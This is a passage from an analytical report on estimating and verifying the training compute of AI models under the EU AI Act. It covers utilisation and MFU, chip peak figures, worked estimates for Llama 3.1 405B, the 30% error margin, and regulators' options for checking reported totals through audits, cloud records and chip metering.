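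### The size of the errors

None of these tests showed a datasheet peak to be false. The errors came from using peaks to predict how much faster one chip is than another. The table divides the speed of the first system in each pair by that of the second:

| Comparison | Claimed, or implied by peaks | Measured, or on equal terms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X to H100, 16-bit matrix multiplication | 1.32 | 0.86 | 1.5 times |
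| H100 to A100, training on 4,096 chips | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 times |
| 910C to H100, fiftieth record, before tuning | 0.76 | 0.23 | 3.3 times |
| 910C to H100, fiftieth record, after tuning | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.5 times |
| Ironwood system to El Capitan | 24.4 | 0.49 | 50 times |

With tuned software, ratios of peak performance at the same precision were off by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Untuned software roughly doubled the error for the 910C. Google's error was far larger and unrelated to software or testing. Anyone could have found it by comparing the two systems' specifications. The table leaves out the Chinese regulators' judgement because they published no ratio to check.

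## Utilisation and the error in a training-compute estimate

In the outside tests, chips mostly ran at between a fifth and nine-tenths of their peak speed. That share is the average utilisation, U, in the EU formula C = N × L × H × U. U is usually the least certain of the four terms, and how a developer obtains it determines how much the chip maker's peak figure, H, matters. If the developer calculates U by dividing its own measured speed by H, the peak figure cancels out of the total.

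### What utilisation measures

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools report is not the utilisation the formula needs. NVIDIA's reference page, *nvmlUtilization_t*, defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period when "one or more kernels was executing". A kernel is a program running on the chip, and a sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that runs for the whole period therefore produces a reading of 100%, even if it uses only one of the H100's 132 blocks. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that the reading can also stay high while a chip waits for data from memory and does little arithmetic.

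Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures the arithmetic. For one chip:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token / peak FLOP/s

Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s. At six operations per parameter for each token, each A100 therefore performed 380 × 6 × 65 × 10⁹ = 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 47.5% of its peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46% because its count includes attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text.

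Chips also have counters that record what their circuits did. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits were running by the clock rate as a share of its maximum. The result includes work that the model's arithmetic didn't require. Some of that extra work is recomputation, in which the chip recalculates intermediate results (activations) that the developer discarded to save memory. Google's language model PaLM ran at 57.8% of peak by the hardware's count, but its MFU was 46.2%. *MLSYSIM* (2026) attributes the gap to recomputation and to combining results from two groups of chips.

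The European Commission describes U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" but doesn't define the term. Erben and colleagues, who use the same formula, define utilisation as achieved speed as a share of peak. That is the sensible reading, and it fits the 50% in the Commission's examples. But a compliance officer who asked an engineer for "GPU utilisation" would probably get the monitoring tool's number. If that number were 95% and the true MFU 40%, the estimated total would be about 2.4 times the true figure.

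### How the peak cancels

Let S be the speed that each chip achieved on the model's arithmetic, in FLOP/s. Then U = S / H, and the formula becomes:

C = N × L × H × (S / H) = N × L × S

An error in the chip maker's peak figure does not affect the estimate if utilisation was calculated from the same figure, because the peak cancels out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, reports about 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU when 16,384 H100s trained the 405-billion-parameter model. That is a utilisation of 40% against the dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 20% against the sparse peak of 1,979. Either way, a thousand such GPUs running for a day perform 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.

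Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run at NVIDIA for 711 hours on 6,144 GPUs. The team normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but switched to 16-bit alone several times for debugging. Each GPU's speed in FLOP/s stayed about the same, but the reported MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. Comparing the two MFU figures alone would wrongly suggest that the chips were doing more work. Multiplying each figure by its own peak would give about the same number of operations per hour.

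The chip's peak performance cancels out of the estimate only if the MFU is multiplied by the same peak it was calculated from. A developer who multiplies an MFU based on the dense peak by the sparse peak from a datasheet doubles the estimate.

The clock can cause a smaller mismatch. The H100's general circuits run at up to 1,980 megahertz, but its matrix circuits reach only 1,830 at low precision, and the 989 peak is based on the lower rate. If a developer divided the counters' clock reading by 1,980 and then multiplied by 989, the total would be about 8% too low.

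The peak figure still affects the total if the developer or regulator assumes a utilisation, reads it from a monitoring tool, or takes it from someone else's run on a different chip. Forecasts often rely on such utilisation figures, and providers need forecasts because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends. A short trial on the same chips avoids the problem by measuring S directly.

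An assumed utilisation must also allow for a chip being unable to sustain its peak performance. In a long run of large 16-bit multiplications, Pedersen and colleagues found that an H100's clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, 74% of the maximum clock speed used to calculate its peak. At that clock speed, the chip can reach at most about 730 teraFLOP/s, close to the 720 that SemiAnalysis measured in its own test.

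A hardware-based estimate that uses MFU is the same as the architecture-based estimate. S is the number of tokens per second per chip multiplied by the operations per token, and N × L × tokens per second per chip is the number of tokens in the whole run. The hardware-based estimate is therefore the number of tokens times the operations per token, and any mistake in the count of operations per token affects both estimates.

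### Counting operations from the model's design

In training, each token passes through the model twice. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The total is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The estimate is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

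The formula leaves out attention, which takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. For most models this omission is small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of the model's operations, in a run that restricted it to tokens within the same document. Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the simple formula and a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens.

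The Commission limits the formula to models with significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This condition is meant to mark where the formula stops working, but it excludes no language models. A twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 11,000, and even a small language model has millions of parameters. The condition therefore can't identify the models for which attention matters.

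Errors are larger when a model uses its parameters unevenly. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation should use the number of active parameters, and for image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, it should account for the picture's size. Training software often counts operations automatically, and the count can be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54.27% and looked like one of the best-run in the company, while the hardware counters gave 25.58%. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing them to the experts, but the software, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, so the software had overstated the operations by a factor of about 2.9.

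Because of a second fault, Megatron-LM treated every layer of a hybrid model as an ordinary attention layer. Together the two faults affected 82 of the 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues compared, or 13%. A developer who reported the software's total to a regulator would have unknowingly overstated the compute used.

The hardware counters revealed both faults, but they are not precise enough to replace the count. Across the 608 jobs, average MFU was 25.1% and the counters' average was 25.0%. For a single job, the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the average MFU. They agreed to within 5 points on jobs using 768 GPUs or more, and large jobs are the ones that matter for compute thresholds. All the researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells the chips and the monitoring software. But the finding reflects badly on NVIDIA's own training software, so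 it is unlikely to be salesmanship.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the web page *Llama 3.1*. Training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. The full-peak figure in the table is those hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds and by the H100's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

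| Method | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × P × D | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Architecture | Detailed count with attention | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | Full peak, no utilisation term | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Hardware | 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 40%, about what Meta reported | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

Only the full-peak figure is above 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. It assumes that 16,000 GPUs never waited for data or for one another, so it isn't an estimate of training compute. But an estimator can reach the same 1.1 × 10²⁶ by taking the H100's 16-bit speed from NVIDIA's datasheet, which gives the sparse figure, and applying the Commission's 50%. Both steps look reasonable, yet together they would put Llama 3.1 405B over the threshold, even though its training compute was less than half that amount.

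The remaining gap between the two methods, 4.4 × 10²⁵ against 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, may come mostly from interruptions. Meta's MFU of 38% to 43% applies to the time when the chips were training, whereas the GPU-hours probably also include time lost to interruptions. In one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, and Meta reports that more than 90% of the time was spent on useful training. Reducing 4.4 × 10²⁵ by a tenth gives about 4.0 × 10²⁵, within 3% of the detailed count. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Meta doesn't specify in the model card which activities the GPU-hours cover.

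U therefore has to cover the same period as L. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady running but 18% averaged over all training steps, which included slow restarts. A developer who used 21% for the whole duration would overestimate the total by 17%.

Every figure in the table is at least 3.8 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the choice of method does not affect Llama's status there. The choice would matter more at a threshold of 10²⁶, which *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment on the Commission's draft, recommended in 2025.

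### The 30% margin

The Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have a true total between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵. The top of that range is over the 10²⁵ threshold. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could also have a true total over the threshold, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10²⁴, falls in this range. A provider that reports between 10²⁵ and about 1.43 × 10²⁵ could have a true total under the threshold.

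The Commission doesn't tell providers to add the margin before they compare their estimate with the threshold. A provider in the doubtful range can therefore honestly report a figure below the threshold when the true figure is above it. The Commission does expect providers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainty, from which an official could see whether the assumptions all push the estimate in the same direction. If Qwen's estimate needed as large an upward correction for attention as Llama's, the total would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

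Errors in the four terms multiply. If the peak is 10% too high and the utilisation is 20% too high, each error is well below 30%, but the total is 32% too high.

Heim wrote in 2024 that the exact accuracy of these methods was not critically important, because training compute was growing by orders of magnitude. That holds for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and will soon hold for most models, but accuracy still matters for providers whose models are close to the threshold.

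### The assumed 50%

Published figures suggest that the Commission's assumed 50% was about right for good training runs a few years ago and is now often too high:

| Training run | Chip | MFU | Effect of assuming 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | A100 | 49.5% | 1% too high |
| PaLM | Google TPU v4 | 46.2% | 8% too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 38% to 43% | 16% to 32% too high |
| 608 jobs at NVIDIA | H100 | 25.1% on average | 2 times too high |
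| Beam | NVIDIA B300 | 18% | 2.8 times too high |

These runs are not a representative sample, because developers are more likely to publish a high MFU and the 608 jobs include small experiments that nobody had tuned. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Even so, someone who knows the chips and hours but has to guess the utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two, far outside the 30% margin.

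The Commission took this risk when it justified its 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. One of the eight models it cited is an image generator that took 200,000 A100-hours to train. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10²³ FLOP. If the real utilisation was 25%, the total was about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the threshold. Rounding the A100's peak down from 312 teraFLOP/s changed the result by only 4%.

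### Precision and recomputation

A hardware-based estimate needs the chip's peak performance at the precision the developer used, but many developers now mix precisions within one run. An ordinary average of the peaks is then wrong, because the chip spends more time on slow operations than on fast ones. Pedersen and colleagues instead use a harmonic mean, which divides the total operations by the time they would take at the peak for each precision.

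On NVIDIA's Rubin the difference is large. Suppose that a run does half its operations at 4 bits, where the dense peak is 35 petaFLOP/s, and half at 16 bits, where it is 4:

1 / (0.5 / 35 + 0.5 / 4) = 7.2 petaFLOP/s

The ordinary average is 19.5, which is 2.7 times too high. The Commission explains how to average the peaks of different chips, weighted by their number, but not how to average precisions on one chip. When several precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest number format, accepting that this may overstate the total. For a run in 16-bit arithmetic, this could at most double the total on an H100, which has no 4-bit mode, but could multiply it by almost nine on Rubin.

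Counting every operation equally, as the Commission requires, also has the drawback of ignoring how much simpler some operations are than others. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on 1-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues estimated from energy use that the factor of 6 in the formula might fall to about 0.16 for such a model. But the Commission's rule counts operations, not the energy they use, so a provider that used 0.16 would in effect be weighting operations by precision.

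Providers may leave recomputed activations out of the total. The architecture-based formula never includes them, so providers who use it need no adjustment. A provider that uses hardware counters has to subtract them. For PaLM, the counters' figure was 25% above the MFU, which is almost the whole margin. MFU excludes recomputation by definition, which is another reason to read U as MFU.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

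Both methods work best for pre-training, the stage in which a model is trained on a fixed body of text. The developer knows the number of tokens because it assembled the text. The number is harder to determine in later stages such as reinforcement learning, where it depends on how many attempts the model makes at its tasks and how long those attempts are.

The computation that providers must count for private synthetic data includes the samples they throw away. The Commission's example is a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. For samples of 1,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters:

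- Generating 100 samples: 100,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- Training on 10 samples: 10,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

A developer that applied the simple formula to the finished training data would count 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for this stage, but the true total is 2.6 × 10¹⁶, more than four times as much.

How much an error in utilisation matters depends on how much compute the training stage uses. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model that researchers built on Llama, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, so an error in it would barely change the total. They describe reinforcement learning as a significant part of total compute for the reasoning models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Few other developers of such models have published any breakdown.

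The industry comment called it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic parts of a dataset and asked the Commission to drop the requirement. Erben and colleagues also recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data, because a developer can store it and train several models on it. In 2024, Heim had proposed counting only pre-training. But the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission had little room to exclude it.

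The objection is also weaker than it sounds. Because discarded data count too, a developer doesn't have to trace which samples were kept, and needs only the total number of tokens its model generated for the purpose, which its servers can log. It is harder to divide the computation when one dataset is used to train several models, and the Commission's annex has no rule for that. A developer also can't easily count the operations behind text it bought from another company's model, whose size it may not know.

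Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exclusion would let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though doing so would also give competitors the data.

The hardware-based method doesn't need a token count, because it measures GPU-hours whatever the chips are doing. But it needs a utilisation figure for each stage, and the pre-training figure can't be used for the others. In the Beam run, the speed of reinforcement learning also depended on how fast finished attempts reached the chips that were learning from them, and chips that wait for work do fewer operations per hour. The method also can't separate work that counts from work that doesn't, such as safety tests or training a separate model to grade the attempts, if both ran on the same chips.

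### Do inflated benchmarks make compute totals unreliable?

The history of processor and database benchmarks suggests a simple argument against compute thresholds:

1. Chip makers inflate their benchmark results.
2. Developers and regulators calculate training compute from chip makers' figures.
3. So the totals are unreliable.

The EU formula uses a chip's peak performance, not a benchmark score, so the fact that some companies have inflated benchmark results doesn't show that the figure in the formula is unreliable. The clearest case of such inflation is SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler.

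None of the outside tests found a false peak figure. A company willing to tune a compiler for a benchmark might also be willing to exaggerate a peak, but a false peak is easier to catch than benchmark tuning. The closest thing to inflation is NVIDIA's habit of printing sparse figures, which are accurate but can lead to a twofold error.

Training-compute totals depend on chip makers' peak performance figures only when somebody assumes the utilisation. An architecture-based estimate doesn't use those figures, and in a hardware-based estimate with a properly measured MFU, the peak cancels out. A stronger objection to relying on chip makers is that they also supply the software that counts operations. In NVIDIA's 288-GPU job, that software overcounted by a factor of 2.9, a far larger error than in any datasheet. The mistake was an accident, and anyone with the model's design could correct it.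 An undercount would be more dangerous, because a developer below the threshold has little reason to look for a mistake.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the chip maker's error is large compared with the others. The evidence points the other way:

| Error | Effect on the total | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention (Llama 3.1 405B) | About 6% too low | Developer |
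| Peak inflated by 10%, utilisation assumed | 10% too high | Chip maker |
| Counting interruptions as training (Llama 3.1 405B) | Up to 11% too high | Developer |
| Counting recomputed activations (PaLM) | 25% too high | Developer |
| Sparse peak with a utilisation based on the dense peak | 2 times too high | Developer, misled by the datasheet |
| Assuming 50% utilisation (Beam) | 2.8 times too high | Whoever makes the estimate |
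| Faulty count of operations (288-GPU job) | 2.9 times too high | Authors of the training software |

The 10% figure is hypothetical, since no test has shown a maker inflating its peak by that much. Most of these errors make the total too high, which would subject a model to the rules too early. A developer hoping to avoid the rules would need a peak figure that was too low. Makers of export-controlled chips do gain from low figures, but NVIDIA's H20 really was slower. Huawei's chips are a more realistic worry, because outside estimates of one chip's peak differ by 6%, and anyone who mistook one die of the two-die 910C for the whole chip would halve the estimated total.

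Many outsiders' estimates of the total are still unreliable, but the reason is uncertainty about utilisation. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, more than the Commission's margin allows. An outsider who knew Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours but not its MFU could only place the total between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵, using the usual MFU range of 20% to 60%. Correcting a 10% error in NVIDIA's peak would barely narrow that range, whereas the developer's own record of training speed would reduce it to a few percent.

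## Checking a reported compute total

A regulator who relies on a developer's own records has to trust the developer. Outsiders can check some terms of the two estimates much more easily than others.

| Term | Who else could confirm it | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Cloud provider, chip seller | Good if the developer rents its chips |
| Hours of use | Cloud provider, electricity supplier | Good from billing records, rough from power use |
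| Peak performance | Any laboratory that has the chip | Good |
| Utilisation | Nobody, unless an inspector reruns part of the training | Weak without the training logs |
| Parameters | Anyone, if the model is public; otherwise an inspector with access to it | Good |
| Training tokens | Nobody | Depends on the developer's data logs |

The chip maker's peak performance figure is among the easiest parts of a reported compute total to check. The number of training tokens is the hardest, because a finished model doesn't show how much text its developer used.

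### Comparing two estimates

In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. They would treat more than a tenfold difference between the two as evidence of non-compliance. The method needs no new law because the regulator can already ask for the inputs.

Flagging only tenfold gaps between estimates is far too loose a check for a rule with a 30% margin. If the true total is T, an estimate that meets the European Commission's margin lies between T / 1.3 and T / 0.7, so two such estimates can differ by a factor of at most 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.9. If they differ by more, at least one of them is outside the margin, but a tenfold check would miss every gap between 1.9 and 10.

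Erben and colleagues were probably looking for evidence of wrongdoing rather than error. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to fraud. That is a good reason not to punish a provider for a twofold gap, but the gap is still worth asking about.

Their way of combining the estimates makes a loose alarm riskier. They suggest taking the harmonic mean, which leans towards the lower figure. Suppose a developer truthfully reports a hardware-based estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and falsely reports an architecture-based one of 5.1 × 10²⁴. The gap is 9.8 times, so there is no alarm, and the harmonic mean is:

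2 / (1 / (5 × 10²⁵) + 1 / (5.1 × 10²⁴)) ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴

This is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, although the true total is five times above it. The Commission did not adopt the harmonic mean. It also did not adopt double reporting, so a provider may choose one method, and officials then have nothing to compare it with unless they ask for more.

A developer that falsifies both estimates can make them agree. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures would not detect fraud. How easily a lie could pass depends on how far the true total is above the threshold. The table takes two imaginary developers whose chips really ran at 40% utilisation and shows what each would have to claim to get just under 10²⁵:

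| True total | Utilisation it would have to claim | Share of training tokens it would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ (the size of Llama 3.1 405B) | 9% | About three-quarters |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 26% | About a third |

An official who had seen a few other reports would question 9%, which is half the figure for the Beam run, but would not notice anything unusual about 26%, which is close to the average for the 608 NVIDIA jobs. Comparing estimates therefore works worst for developers just over the threshold.

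### Cloud, power and cluster records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep billing records. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to find out what kind of work a customer did and how much. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. To estimate the amount of computing, an official would multiply the chips' combined peak performance by the hours and an assumed utilisation, or use data on traffic between the chips.

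Such records give an upper limit on compute, so they are better for showing that a developer stayed under a threshold than that it crossed one. An H100 running constantly at its dense 8-bit peak would do about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a customer that rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have reached 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips. For NVIDIA's Rubin at its dense 4-bit peak, the cutoff is only about 79,000 GPU-hours, or 46 days on a single rack of 72 GPUs. No real run would be that fast, but the calculation rules out far fewer customers than it used to.

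The chip maker's peak performance figure matters more when an outsider checks a compute total than when the developer estimates it. A developer that measures its utilisation divides by the peak figure and later multiplies by it, so the figure cancels out. An outsider with only a bill has to use the datasheet peak and guess which precision the developer used.

The method also has legal and practical gaps. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives officials any right to cloud companies' data. A developer could split its work between several cloud companies. One that owns its data centres, or belongs to the same group as its cloud company, has no independent supplier whose records could be used to check its total. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a voluntary version, which would help an honest developer just under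 the threshold by letting it ask its cloud company for the records and submit them as proof.

Officials could also estimate chip-hours from electricity use. Providers must document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, but the Act lets a provider that doesn't know the figure calculate it from its computing resources. The industry comment *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* mentions deriving energy consumption as one reason companies will track compute anyway. An energy figure calculated from the compute figure can't be used to check it, so an official would need meter readings or the electricity bill. Even then, the estimate would be rough. If a site draws between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including servers and cooling, a bill for 30 gigawatt-hours could mean between 20 million and 30 million chip-hours.

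These methods all start from a run that the developer has declared. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for undeclared runs by keeping a map of large computing clusters, based on company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. They also suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. President Biden's order, since revoked, included versions of both proposals, and required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

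A cutoff of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be too high for the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because a cluster just below the cutoff, at 50% utilisation, could reach that total in a little over two days. The cutoff's meaning also depends on precision, since reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 2,900 Rubins at 4 bits. A map of large clusters shows which companies could have trained a large model but doesn't establish that they did. Meta, for example, publicly announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

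Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a developer has falsified both estimates. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at developers and cloud companies. But few people could recognize a false total, because they would need to know both what is in the training logs and what the company told the EU.

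### Working back from a model's performance

Erben and colleagues also propose estimating compute from a model's performance. Scaling laws predict that performance improves smoothly as compute grows, so a model that does unusually well for its reported compute would prompt an investigation. Officials could make this check without confidential data.

The evidence from 2026 counts against this method. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish is right, a test based on performance would cast suspicion on an honest developer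 with efficient methods.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that officials can't use the past relationship between compute and performance to check a reported total. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. They measured log perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If each fall of 0.022 still went with a fivefold increase in compute, as in earlier years, a year at the new rate would imply that compute had grown about 90,000-fold, which is absurd. Most of the gain must have come from something other than compute.

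Comparing performance with the amount of training works in MLPerf because every company in its closed division trains the same model to the same target. Commercial developers train different models on different data, and a regulator has no reference run to compare them with.

### What officials may demand

The EU's AI Office can already ask for every term in both formulas. Providers must document their training compute, training time and model design, and hand over the documentation on request. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand further information, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider for a misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, who may get access to the source code. An expert reading the code that counts operations could have caught the fault in NVIDIA's training software.

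The office's powers to visit a data centre are less clear. The regulation that amended the Act in July 2026 gave the AI Office the power to conduct on-site inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The same regulation extended the office's supervision of finished AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. It is uncertain whether inspectors could also use the inspection power to examine the logs of a training cluster.

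The office has described its approach as collaborative and staged, and it encourages informal contact while a model is still in training. Providers that haven't signed the EU's code of practice can expect more requests for information. The office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than its reported compute, so a false total does not guarantee that a model avoids designation.

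US state laws give officials less information for checking a total. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but California's law does not require developers to file their totals. Each developer decides whether it has crossed the threshold and, if it has, must publish its safety policies and report serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. But an attorney general who suspected that a company had wrongly placed itself below the threshold would first have to obtain its training records. California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly staff responsible for safety risks, which may leave out the engineers who know the compute total.

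McCandlish's statement shows how little the public learns under this arrangement. California counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning as well as in the first training run, so a figure for a single run is not enough to determine whether the law covers a given Claude model.

### Which benchmark rules would transfer

The benchmark organisations have spent decades getting competing companies to report honestly, and several of their rules have an obvious counterpart for training compute.

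The TPC's practice of full disclosure can be partly applied to compute totals. Erben and colleagues say a provider should be ready to disclose the clusters used in each training phase, the measured utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the duration, and the model's design. That would be close to a TPC disclosure report, except that only officials would read it. The European Commission promises to protect business secrets, and the industry comment calls a model's compute total potentially "highly sensitive". This is true of some developers, but Meta published the inputs for Llama 3.1 405B.

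Erben and colleagues say that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes a log from each chip unwieldy. They would accept averages instead. An average is much easier to invent than 100,000 logs, so officials should at least be able to demand the logs of a few chips they choose.

The most useful rule to borrow would be the TPC's requirement, in place since 1993, for an independent auditor. A TPC auditor can rerun the test. Nobody will repeat a whole training run for an audit, but an auditor could rerun a short stretch of it from a saved copy of the model and measure the operations per step and the speed of each chip. Erben and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. At that price, rerunning a thousandth of the work would cost about $7,000. To calculate the total, the auditor would then need only the number of steps, which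 should be available from the logs and the dated copies of the model.

Timing is harder. A vendor may not publish a TPC score until the auditors have finished, but an AI developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows this with confidence only days to two weeks before the main training run begins. At that point an auditor could check only the planned compute, not the total used. The natural time for an audit is between training and release, but a database audit usually takes three or four months, and an audit that long would be a heavy burden on companies that release several models a year. Who pays the auditor is also an old problem, which the Commission could avoid by appointing the expert itself under Article 92.

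The most important check that benchmarks have and compute reports lack is scrutiny by rivals. SPEC, the TPC and MLPerf all depend on competitors who read each other's results and want to find faults. Rivals can't do this with compute reports, which are confidential. Companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office, but they must give reasons, and they don't see the compute figures either. Outsiders' estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to justify accusing anyone near the threshold.

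MLPerf submitters see one another's code before the public does, which is one way around secrecy. AI developers would be unlikely to accept that for their largest models. The AI Office could do some of the checking that rivals do in MLPerf, because it is the only body that can see many companies' reports side by side. It could notice that one developer claims half the utilisation that others get from the same chips. It would need staff who know what utilisation is typical, and they would lack a competitor's commercial motive to keep looking.

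For compute totals, the equivalent of a ban on benchmark specials would be a ban on arrangements that lower the count without lowering what the model can do. The Commission already has the beginnings of one in its general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, a test of purpose much like the TPC's Clause 0.2. But a developer could use the exclusions listed beside that rule to lower its count, by publishing its synthetic data or by training a large model only to distil it into a smaller one that it sells. Either might also make business sense. As under Clause 0.2, someone would have to judge whether the method has any use apart from lowering the count, and a court could review the AI Office's judgement.

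Sanctions would be the easiest of the benchmark organisations' methods to apply to reported compute totals, and they would be much heavier. The TPC fined Oracle $10,000, while the Commission's fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. But a large fine deters little if nobody expects to be caught, and the benchmark organisations caught violations mainly because results were public and hostile readers checked them.

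### Counting operations on the chip

If the chip kept a reliable record, a regulator would not have to trust the developer's logs. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips log their own activity, officials inspect the logs regularly, and governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large unmonitored stock.

Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would occasionally log the model's current parameters. The developer would keep a transcript of its training and would have to show an inspector that the transcript leads to those parameters. This would tie the operations to a particular model, whereas a count of operations alone would include work that providers may leave out.

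The technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they thought full use would need a joint effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers around the world. The counting part is closer to ready than that suggests, because NVIDIA's chips already have counters. On large jobs, these roughly match the utilisation calculated from the model's design. But they also count recomputed activations, and the developer reads them through software on machines it controls. There is still no record that the chip's owner can't alter.

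Metering would also give the chip maker a much larger role. Today its peak performance figure is one term in the calculation. Any laboratory can test that figure, and it often cancels out. If the chip produced the total, regulators would rely on the manufacturer's circuits and code, and they would need independent tests of the meter. The chip tests that the US Commerce Department introduced in January 2026 are not a precedent, because they cover a chip's rated performance and not its later use. Older chips without a secure log would remain in use for years.

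### Standards before checks

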